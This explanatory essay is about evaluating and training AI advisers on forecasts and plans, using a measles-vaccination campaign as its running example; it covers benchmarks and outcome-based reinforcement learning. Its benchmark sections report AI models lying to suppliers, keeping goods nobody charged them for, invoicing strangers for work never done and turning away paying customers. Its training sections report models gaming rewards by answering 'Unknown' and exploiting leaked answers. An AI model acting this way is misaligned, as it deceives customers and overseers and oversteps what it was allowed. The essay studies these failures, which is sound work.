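The agency should have the adviser record a forecast for every serious option, including doing nothing, before anyone chooses. Officials should also record why they chose as they did, so that a later analyst can work out which districts were likely to get the campaign. The agency will be able to score only the chosen option's forecast directly, but it will have the others on file if a comparison case turns up. Recording them also prevents the adviser from later lowering its estimate of how things would have gone without the campaign to make its advice look better.

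When the adviser rates two options within a point or two of each other and neither could do serious harm, the agency can choose between them by coin toss. If the forecasts are right, it loses about a point at most on average. Over many such decisions, it builds up a record of fair comparisons.

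## Judging long plans by how they turned out

A lottery among districts can show whether a campaign helped, but a long plan also rests on many smaller predictions, about money, staff and how parents will react. Plans seldom state these as predictions. "We will work with schools to rebuild trust" could fit almost any result. Before it acts, the agency can make the plan gradable:

1. List every claim that has to be true for the plan to work, including claims about the agency itself, such as that it can hire enough nurses.
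2. Turn each claim into a question with a date, and ask the adviser for its probability if the earlier steps have succeeded.
3. Fix the stopping points, meaning the results at which the agency will give up or change course.
4. Write down the alternatives, including doing nothing, and the result the adviser expects from each.
5. Date the record and lock it.

Suppose the adviser writes a plan for one state where 91% of kindergarteners have had the measles vaccine:

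| By | Claim |
|---|---|
| June 2027 | The legislature has paid for school clinics. |
| December 2027 | At least 90% of the target schools have held one. |
| June 2028 | The parents of at least half the unvaccinated children there have consented. |
| Autumn 2029 | Coverage among new kindergarteners is at least 93%. |
| Autumn 2031 | It is at least 95%. |

The state will stop as soon as it misses one of these. The adviser expects coverage in 2031 to be 92% if the state only sends reminder letters, and 90% if it does nothing.

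### Five steps at 80%

If a plan has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A planner who finds each step likely may still claim 90% for the whole plan, which would require each step to have almost a 98% chance.

Suppose the planner gave the plan a 90% chance of success, a sceptic gave it 33%, and the plan fails. The planner had given failure a 10% chance and the sceptic 67%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by 6.7 to 1. That is fairly strong evidence from one result, but it doesn't show which step was wrong.

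Step-by-step forecasts show which part of a plan the planner got wrong. If the money arrives and the clinics open, but only a quarter of parents consent, the planner was wrong about parents and may still be good at predicting budgets. The state also finds this out in 2028 instead of 2031. Later steps still get less testing, but a small trial can help, such as asking parents at three schools for consent before the legislature votes.

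A plan with a 33% chance of success can still be worth trying. Suppose success is worth $30 million and the plan has five steps that cost $2 million each. If the state commits to all five steps at the start, it spends $10 million for an expected benefit of $9.8 million. If it stops at the first failure, it spends only $6.7 million on average, for an expected net gain of $3.1 million, even though the plan still fails about two times in three.

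### Outcome bias

People tend to think worse of a decision when they know it turned out badly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to undergraduates, who understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The students still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. His choice was reasonable whether or not he won, because the gamble was worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to +30, students rated the choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing, according to NewEdge Wealth, an investment firm.

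The first of the five studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people and found the bias again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

It can be reasonable to think less of a plan because it failed. The man's odds were known, so his loss was no evidence about his judgement. But nobody knows the true odds of a vaccination plan, so its failure is some evidence that the planner misjudged them. An official who thought the planner and the sceptic equally likely to be right should, after a failure, give the planner a 13% chance of being right. Outcome bias means marking the planner down further than that, or blaming a planner who had honestly given the plan a 33% chance of success.

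When a plan fails, the agency can use the locked record to look for the cause:

- **Bad execution.** The steps under the agency's control didn't happen as written. Perhaps half the clinics opened on the wrong day.
- **Bad plan.** The agency did its part, but the claims about the world were wrong, or the plan asked for something impossible. If it needed 40 nurses in a county that has ten, the empty posts are the planner's fault.
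- **Bad luck.** Something happened that the planner had given a sensible, low probability, such as a hurricane that closed the schools.

When a plan fails, bad luck and a bad plan are the hardest causes to tell apart. A step with an 80% chance of success still fails one time in five, so a planner who always says 80% when the true chance is 50% can blame any single failure on luck. Only the record over many steps and plans can show whether the failures came from bad luck or bad planning.

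### Giving plans to strangers

Researchers can separate the effect of a plan from the effect of the people who carry it out by assigning plans at random. Si and colleagues did this when they compared AI and human research ideas. Each of 43 researchers chose some topics they knew, then received a random idea from those topics without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. People had written 19 of the ideas and AI had written 24, all for new ways of prompting language models. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

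As with expected effectiveness, the AI ideas started ahead on every measure and finished behind. These are average scores out of ten:

| | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Execution doesn't seem to explain the difference. Reviewers found that the papers followed the original ideas about equally closely (6.5 for human ideas and 6.4 for AI ideas), and the quality of the code was the same. The researchers did spend less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas, though they knew the AI ideas' topics slightly better.

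Some AI ideas were hard to carry out as written. One required a dataset that doesn't exist. Six involved having people judge the results, sometimes native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Excluding those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

More likely, the first reviewers were judging how good each idea would be if it worked. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". This is like grading the five-step plan on the value of 95% coverage without considering its 33% chance of success.

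The first scores also did little to predict which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after testing was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, though with so few ideas a moderate positive correlation remains possible. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but each idea was tried only once, so we can't tell whether any single idea failed because of the idea, the researcher or chance. A prompting method that takes three months to test is also a small plan, and strategies that take years may go wrong in other ways.

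### Predicting the result of an experiment

A trained model may be able to predict which research ideas will work, even if reviewers can't. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two competing methods from an AI paper did better on most of the tests the paper reported. They trained it on 6,000 older pairs of methods and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it was right 77% of the time.

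Without the training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time scored around 50%. The researchers call this random guessing, which is a bit harsh. They asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted a model as wrong if it changed its answer, so guessing at random each time would have scored 25%.

The researchers also recruited 25 experts and gave each of 45 pairs to five of them. The experts' majority answer was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The experts spent about nine minutes on each answer, far less than people would normally spend before committing months of work. The gap of seven pairs is also suggestive evidence, at best, that the system is better.

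The most relevant test for planning used 33 comparisons based on ideas that Si and colleagues had paid researchers to carry out. The comparisons were unpublished, so the system could not have seen the answers. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each comparison was between a new idea and an existing method, so the system also needs to beat a simple rule such as always picking the existing method.

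*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used results from public leaderboards and found that small trained models matched or beat leading general-purpose models. It does not establish how much such a model would help someone choose what to work on.

These studies measure whether a model can pick the better of two written plans. A model could be good at this and still be unable to write a good plan or judge whether either plan is worth funding. But an agency that can fund only three of twenty proposals would gain a lot from even 64% accuracy, if models could also reach it outside AI research.

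### Running a vending machine for a year

Other researchers let the AI carry out its own plan. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It has one simulated year to find suppliers, haggle, set prices and deal with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

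The first version, *Vending-Bench* (2025), tested whether models could keep doing simple tasks sensibly over a long run. They often couldn't, and their performance worsened as the run went on. By late September 2026, the best models no longer had this problem. GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, but this figure doesn't come from a person playing.

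Averaging several runs of the same simulated year removes some of the luck, which is impossible with a real business because the year can't be repeated. But the average doesn't explain why a model did well. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why, and that newer tests also track progress along the way or trace profits to particular actions.

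The balance also doesn't show an owner whether the model made its money honestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. GPT-6 Astra made more money without lying.

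### Real shops and real customers

Anthropic has run a real version in its offices since 2025. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop. It lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". In the second phase, the business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

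The shop did improve, but it is hard to credit the improvement to better planning. The shop got newer models and better tools, such as software for keeping track of customers, and Anthropic kept changing the setup, with no clean break between the phases. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that customers could still manipulate the AI. Project Vend shows that a company can build a profitable shop around an AI, but the model, the tools and the engineers all contributed to that result.

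A newer test lets the AI choose the business as well. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real companies, with $1,000 for each company. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money by the end of that time. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it made no sales. It spent little on advertising and turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business, and Gemini 4 Neon made the other sale and lost an average of $256.

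By this measure, a model that left the money in the bank would have beaten all three. This is largely because the test stopped after three days, and a new business pays for advertising before it has regular customers. Of Fable's businesses, the funeral-programme printer took in the most, $338, and also lost the most, $503. Three days is too short to tell whether it was a bad idea or had an ordinary start. A fairer test would also have asked each model at the start to forecast its sales after three days, a month and a year, and scored those forecasts.

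Judging by profit alone is also risky when an AI can reach strangers. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300 and were told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, but Qwen 3.8 had invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. The company cancelled the invoices, but if a few people had paid, Qwen would have ranked first.

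### Plans that change along the way

Si and colleagues let the researchers adjust details such as datasets, but not the central method, so their study graded each idea as first written. Vending-Bench lets a model change its prices and suppliers every day, so the score also reflects how the model notices problems and revises its plan in response.

If the state can revise the five-step plan and rescue half of the steps that would otherwise fail, each step's chance of success rises from 80% to 90%, and the chance of reaching the goal rises from 33% to 59%. Both figures are valid, so whoever writes the question has to specify whether it is about the plan as written or about reaching the goal after any changes. For the chance of reaching the goal to be 90%, the state would have to rescue about nine in ten of the steps that would otherwise fail.

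The obvious abuse is to revise the target. A planner who promised 95% coverage could see in 2030 that the state was stuck at 92%, lower the goal to 92% and declare success. The agency can prevent this by keeping the original question open and averaging the planner's Brier scores on it over the whole period. Suppose the planner gives a 90% chance of reaching 95% coverage for three years and a 20% chance for the last two, and the state never reaches it. The average score is (3 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.04)/5, or about 0.50. That is better than the 0.81 for staying at 90%, so the planner gets credit for noticing the problem, but worse than the 0.11 for a sceptic who said 33% from the start.

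The agency can treat each revision as a small plan of its own. If the adviser proposes moving the clinics to evenings in 2028, it should state the chance of reaching 95% with and without the change.

Grading the revision policy takes many runs, in a simulator or across many districts, because a single campaign shows only how the policy handled one series of events. What the agency should grade depends on how it will use the adviser. If it will buy a written plan and carry it out alone, the first version matters most. If the adviser will run the campaign for ten years, the agency should care more about how the adviser revises the plan, and could start by giving it a few districts where mistakes would do little harm.

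## Training on outcomes that arrive late

The agency can use outcomes to decide how far to trust its adviser, and a developer can use them to improve it. In outcome-based training, a model makes forecasts, and a program turns the results into rewards that adjust the model. One round might go like this:

1. Choose a question whose answer the model can't have learned, such as whether the CDC would count at least 2,400 measles cases by 6 August 2026.
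2. Give the model news from no later than 1 June and have it write several separate attempts. Each contains some reasoning and ends in a probability.
3. Settle the question. The CDC counted 2,465 cases, so the answer is yes.
4. Score each attempt with a proper scoring rule. If the reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better, an attempt that said 60% gets −0.16 and one that said 80% gets −0.04.
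5. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write attempts like the better one.

One round teaches the model little and may teach it the wrong lesson, since 60% may have been the better forecast in June. Over thousands of questions, a proper score should favour honest probabilities, but only if step 5 keeps the rewards in proportion, which the most popular method does not do.

### Stored events and live ones

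Most researchers train on events that have already happened but are new to the model. For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues froze a news archive at dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and generated yes-or-no questions about what came next. The answers are known before training starts, so the model can train on thousands of questions without waiting for events to happen. But any leak that would spoil a backtest also spoils the training, because the model learns to exploit it for reward.

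In a live loop, the model forecasts events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one that runs on a daily cycle. Each day it uses 72 websites to generate about 2,047 questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on a certain date. It keeps 500, chosen to balance subjects and avoid near-duplicates. At 8:00 p.m. the model searches the web and makes its forecasts, and the software stores each attempt with its searches, reasoning and probability. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the software looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the model.

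Answers can't leak into a live training loop because they don't exist when the model makes its predictions, but some arrive late. Over five days, about 36% of the questions had no answer at the scheduled check, and FutureWorld drops these questions even if the answer appears a day later. Han and colleagues leave longer delays for future work.

Three small models trained for eight days, and each day's version answered the same 500 test questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved as training went on. The models could also visit prediction-market sites, so they may have learned partly to look up the market price.

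### Group-relative policy optimisation

The usual method for step 5 is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics. Older methods keep a second model in memory to estimate how much reward to expect on each problem. GRPO instead compares the model's attempts at a problem with each other. Levy (2025) reports in an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, that this uses about 40% less memory.

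Suppose the model makes G attempts at one question. If their rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the attempt with reward rᵢ gets an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ.

A positive advantage means that the attempt beat its group's average, and the update makes the model more likely to write it. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. For each token, let ρ be the probability that the model gives it now, divided by the probability that the model gave it when writing the attempt. GRPO then adjusts the model to increase

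min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

averaged over the tokens in each attempt and then over the attempts. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, there is nothing to gain from making a good token more than 1.2 times as likely as before, so one lucky attempt can't change the model too much. The standard version also subtracts a small penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

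This works well in mathematics, where an attempt is simply right or wrong. In forecasting, dividing by σ makes the model overconfident.

### Why dividing by the spread goes wrong

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 78%, 80% and 82% in three attempts. The last two columns of the table below show each attempt's advantage, averaged over both outcomes, with yes counting four times as much as no.

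| Attempt | Reward if yes | Reward if no | Average advantage, mean subtracted only | Average advantage, also divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | −0.0484 | −0.6084 | −0.00013 | −0.75 |
| 80% | −0.0400 | −0.6400 | +0.00027 | +0.03 |
| 82% | −0.0324 | −0.6724 | −0.00013 | +0.72 |

If the program subtracts only the mean, training encourages only the 80% attempt. If it also divides by σ, training strongly favours 82%. Before that division, the rewards are about four times as far apart after a no as after a yes, which offsets a no being four times less likely. Dividing by σ removes this difference in spread, so 82%, the boldest attempt, gains about as much from a yes as it loses from a no, and a yes is four times as likely.

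Ye and colleagues, who published their forecasting system AlphaBet in October 2026, worked out what the model ends up aiming for. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k given the evidence, and σ(k) the spread of the rewards when k happens. With large groups, the target moves from q(k) to

[q(k)/σ(k)] / Σⱼ [q(j)/σ(j)],

which is q(k)/σ(k) rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

For Brier rewards and attempts clustered near a correct 0.8, the spread of the rewards is proportional to 0.2 after a yes and to 0.8 after a no. Dividing each outcome's probability by its spread gives 0.8/0.2 = 4 for yes and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for no, so the target for yes is 4/4.25, or about 0.94. Once the attempts cluster near 0.94, the target becomes 0.985, and then 0.996. Each step multiplies the forecast's odds by four, the true odds of the event, so repeated steps push the forecast towards 1. The forecast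 for an event with a 20% chance moves towards 0 in the same way. Real training is less tidy because the target shifts with every update. Switching to the log score doesn't help, since it gives the same targets.

The remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by σ. Ye and colleagues prove that the average update then has the same direction as with the raw scores, and its size is multiplied by 1 − 1/G. Their proof assumes that all the attempts have the same evidence, which isn't true when each one runs its own searches. In their experiments, however, dividing by σ steadily worsened both the Brier score and the log score, while the outcome the model rated most likely happened about as often as before.

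Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already found this problem for yes-or-no questions. They simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. Standard GRPO pushed the forecasts to 1% or 99%, the most extreme answers available. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then used results from real experiments to train a language model to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same either way, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

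Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, also found that standard GRPO produced more extreme forecasts on Polymarket questions. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. One attempt called an event's probability "almost zero" and then answered exactly 0. The version without the division sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for that.

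### What the training achieves

*Future-as-Label* has the simplest design. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 questions that settled within days or weeks. The model made four attempts at each question, and they rewarded each attempt with its log score, subtracting only the mean of the four scores. On 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, the Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and the calibration error fell by half. A model seven times larger scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model gave 0.239, so reducing random variation alone would not have achieved the same gain.

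Before the forecasting training, the model was barely better than answering 50% every time, so it had plenty of room to improve. The test questions start in February 2025, two months before Qwen3's release, so its original training data may have included some of the answers. Both versions of the model share that data, but the forecasting training could have taught the model to use it. All four authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company with a proprietary system for generating such training questions.

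In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer open-ended questions such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister. They used about 52,000 training questions that other models had written from news articles. On 302 later questions, OpenForecaster's Brier score was better than that of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model.

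On open questions, the model gives one answer and the probability that it is right. Chandak and colleagues first used a Brier-type reward, under which an honest forecaster whose best guess has a 5% chance of being right scores only 0.0025 (0.05²) on average. Giving no real answer scores 0, which is almost as good, and the model learned to say "Unknown" on about 40% of questions. This fell to about 4% when the researchers added a full point for a correct answer. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so it gives the model no reason to exaggerate its confidence.

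AlphaBet also trains the model to look for evidence. Ye and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and Amazon, trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, having it search a dated news archive and forecast each event at several dates before it settled. On 230 later events, training improved its score on the doubled Brier scale from 0.731 to 0.626, as mentioned earlier. Other models, which had no search tools, scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles the trained version had found than with those the untrained version had found. When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the gain therefore came from drawing better probabilities from the evidence, and a smaller part came from finding better evidence.

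In the same paper, Ye and colleagues used OpenForecaster's method to train GLM-4.5-Air, and the model's Brier score was 0.765, slightly worse than before training. This may be because the model had learned from articles that someone else had selected, and it searched less in the test than the untrained version did. The same training did improve scores on a second set of questions. Ye and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method.

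*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, October 2026) describes another attempt to train search and forecasting together. The authors, who work for a company called Future Principle, trained a small Qwen model on 2,113 Polymarket questions, asked 7 to 90 days before they settled. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). That difference is far too small to separate from luck, though the paper presents it as beating the leading models. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both.

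These questions were hard because the researchers had kept only those with market prices between 10% and 90%. Training did improve the model in other ways. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it submitted a forecast nearly every time, up from 79% of the time. Its searches per question also fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. Thinking Machines, whose training service Mantic used, published the post on its site. Training raised the model's score on Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where always predicting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's research notes and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points. Mantic also found that training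 was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because a Brier penalty can't exceed 1.

None of the trained models has clearly beaten the market. In the 2025 Polymarket study, training improved the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190, using the combined forecasts of seven runs, but the market price scored 0.151. On Afifi's questions, the market price scored 0.189. AlphaBet typically gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability the crowd did, up from about half before training. But most of these are fairly small open models, and a stronger model might do better with the same training.

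### Answers hidden in the training data

A training question can give away its own answer. When Chandak and colleagues had a model write questions from news articles, over 40% of those that passed the first checks contained the answer word for word, often in the background notes. A model trained on such questions learns to look for the answer in the question, which won't help with real forecasts. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made OpenForecaster worse than no training. Training helped after the researchers removed the giveaways, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the giveaways removed.

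One training question can also reveal the answer to another. Suppose a model trains on a question from October about whether the US will lose its measles elimination status, and is rewarded for predicting that it will. It then trains on a question from June about that year's case count. The first reward has made it more likely to predict a big outbreak, so it does well on the second question and is rewarded for using information that no forecaster could have had in June.

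For this reason, the 2025 Polymarket study took its questions in date order and used each only once. The study warns that on a second pass the model "learns the future". Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order, so the order may matter less than avoiding repeats. How much the order matters probably also depends on how many questions are about the same events.

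The test period should start after all the training outcomes have occurred, but in some studies it doesn't. In *Future-as-Label*, the last training forecasts are from 30 January 2025 and the first test forecasts are from 1 February. Since some questions took weeks to settle, the model probably trained on a few outcomes from after the test had begun. Mantic's overlap is much larger, with training questions from August 2024 to December 2025 and test questions from the second quarter of 2025. The test questions weren't in the training set, but the model had trained on what happened in the months after them. Nobody outside Mantic can tell how much of the 7-point gain this explains.

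### One noisy bit per event

A yes-or-no event gives the model a single bit of feedback, and much of that is luck. Levy tested whether a model can learn from such a signal, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model got rewards for coming close to the right answer. For a second copy, a random draw replaced the right answer, so an answer of 70 had a 70% chance of becoming 100 and otherwise became 0. A third copy got rewards only for using the right format. Levy ran the random version twice, with different draws. One run did nearly as well as the copy trained on the right answers, and the other did not much better than the copy rewarded only for format.

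This was a very small model, and there were only two runs. But real events are harder in that similar ones are rare. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American presidential elections, which happen only every four years.

A market price can be a steadier training target than the outcome. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, the outcome (0% or 100%) is always 50 points away from the true probability, while a price of 60% is only ten points away. But errors in outcomes average out. Over 25 similar events, the share that happened will typically be within about ten points of the true probability, and over 100 events within about five. If the market always prices such events ten points too high, averaging more prices won't reduce that error. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest training on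 prices when there are few similar events and on outcomes when there are many.

Beating the market is hard for a model trained only on market prices. Levy trained small models on prices from Polymarket's 512 busiest questions, and they came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Matching prices more closely does not show that the small models predicted the outcomes more accurately.

AlphaBet reuses each outcome to score forecasts from about four dates per event. This improved the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626, compared with using one date per event and the same number of updates. Reusing outcomes doesn't make them less noisy, since one surprise result affects the scores of all four forecasts.

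### Longer waits

Training data consist mostly of questions that settle quickly. FutureWorld's settle the next day, and even Afifi's longest wait was 90 days. One reason is that a question has to start after the model's knowledge ends and settle before training. If that window is 18 months, a one-month question can start almost anywhere in it, but a one-year question has to start in the first six months, and a ten-year question doesn't fit.

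In AlphaBet, the benefit of training on several dates was largest for forecasts made more than 14 days before an event settled, at 0.072, compared with 0.017 for forecasts made in the last three days. It is somewhat encouraging that the gains aren't confined to events that are about to happen, but two weeks is still much shorter than ten years.

A live loop could in principle store today's attempts until 2036, but by then nobody would be using the model that produced them. GRPO's ratio ρ compares the model being trained with the one that produced the attempt, and after ten years the two would be very different. A new model could answer the old questions, but its training data would probably include the outcomes.

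Lee and colleagues suggest training on a later forecast instead of waiting for the outcome. The agency could ask the model for the chance of fewer than 500 measles cases in 2036, then in 2028 reward the attempts that came closest to a well-informed forecast made that year. That forecast would draw on two years of real news and be a less noisy signal than a single yes-or-no outcome. But the model would also learn any mistakes that forecasters still shared in 2028.

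The only long-range evidence in these studies is about consistency. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on questions that run to 2028 and found that training made its forecasts contradict each other less overall. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the model, adds that the model got worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. Most of the questions haven't settled, so we don't know whether the forecasts became more accurate.

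### From forecasts to plans

GRPO needs several attempts at the same problem, which is easy to arrange for forecasts. One CDC count can grade sixteen forecasts, because the forecasts normally don't change the count. Grading sixteen vaccination plans would require sixteen campaigns that all start from the same situation, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real state.

It is also hard to tell which actions deserve credit for a good forecast. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if a model makes thirty searches and then forecasts well, the useless searches get as much credit as the one that mattered. These errors average out over many attempts, but slowly. In one version of AlphaBet, the model kept notes from one forecast date to the next and did slightly worse than the version without notes (0.630 against 0.626), though the difference is small enough to be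 chance. Ye and colleagues think the reason may be that the model gets no reward for writing notes that help later forecasts.

A ten-year campaign involves thousands of decisions and ends in one result. Suppose hiring nurses a year earlier raises the campaign's chance of success from 50% to 52%. With the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% statistical power, detecting the difference would take about 9,800 campaigns with early hiring and as many without it. Rewarding the intermediate steps would give faster feedback, but the model would learn to hit proxies for success.

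Training on delayed outcomes improves short-range forecasts. Several groups have found this with different models, mostly on questions that settled within about three months, and the leaks and weak baselines probably don't explain all of the gains. None of these studies shows that the training makes forecasts years ahead more accurate, and none trains a model to write or carry out a long plan. The agency could train its adviser on measles campaign outcomes that are known within months, such as how many clinics open on time or how many parents consent. To test whether this improves whole plans, it could have the trained and untrained versions each write plans for a few dozen districts, then assign the plans at random.

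## How far a good record can be trusted

Suppose that by the end of 2028 the measles adviser has answered 3,000 questions and scored better than the market price. Nearly all of them settled within six months. The agency now has to decide how much to rely on the adviser's forecast of a 70% chance that the campaign will bring the country below 500 cases in 2036.

An adviser's good record on short-term questions supports its forecast on a long-term one only if that question is hard in the same way, the adviser answers it by much the same method, and the adviser has no motive to answer the two differently.

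Even within one subject, a longer horizon changes what the outcome depends on and how the adviser can forecast it. The CDC's case count by August depends mostly on how fast known outbreaks are growing, and the adviser can extrapolate from last week's total. The 2036 total depends on several elections, vaccine budgets and what today's teenagers will believe when they have children. For that forecast, the adviser has no recent count to extrapolate from and probably no market price to look up.

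### Ten years ahead and more

In mid-2026 Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI forecaster how likely it was that Americans' rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on the interpretation of the question. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but forecasters whose records all come from questions with much shorter time horizons could make the same mistakes about 2040.

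Old predictions are hard to use to fill the gap, though people made thousands of them about the year 2000. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such records for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and found little to learn from them. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough to grade, but a 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access" by 1991 could mean access for thousands of people or for billions. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over, researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them started at age 15.

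Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. There is also usually no record of what a simple rule would have predicted at the time. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises went back to check the results. The tournaments that made superforecasters famous don't help much in judging long-range forecasting either, since most of their questions ran for one to six months. This lack of evidence doesn't show that long-range forecasting fails, so its feasibility remains an open question.

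The best record so far began as a sideline to Tetlock's early research. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists and well-educated generalists to forecast which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would move over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Nuclear status and borders both change slowly. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, spending about a minute on each country. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers once the last of the 25-year questions had settled.

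| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where a change came within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in Brier score per extra year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The nuclear specialists did clearly better than the generalists. At 10 and 25 years, they also beat a baseline that was unfairly given the actual rate of change. Of the specialists' forecasts above 50%, 77% came true, compared with 55% of the generalists', so the specialists weren't just predicting change everywhere. On borders, being a specialist made no detectable difference.

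This is evidence that some people can forecast some things decades ahead, but there isn't much of it. Only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' lead depends heavily on how people rated those three. The statistical test treated 126 combinations of country and horizon as if they were independent. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they picked easy questions and that the period was calm.

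In the study, forecasts about borders lost accuracy faster as the time range grew than forecasts on the other subject did, and specialists had no advantage on borders even at short range. The study covers only two subjects, but if the pattern is general, an adviser that can't beat a simple rule on next year's measles count is unlikely to forecast 2036 well. It is less certain that an adviser that does beat the rule will forecast 2036 well.

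The agency can also check now whether the adviser's risk estimates rise sensibly over longer periods. If an event has a constant chance f each year, and the years are independent, its chance over T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 1% yearly chance becomes 63% over a century. When Tetlock's forecasters gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years, their longer forecasts mostly rose by less than this formula implies. The nuclear specialists' forecasts came closest to the formula.

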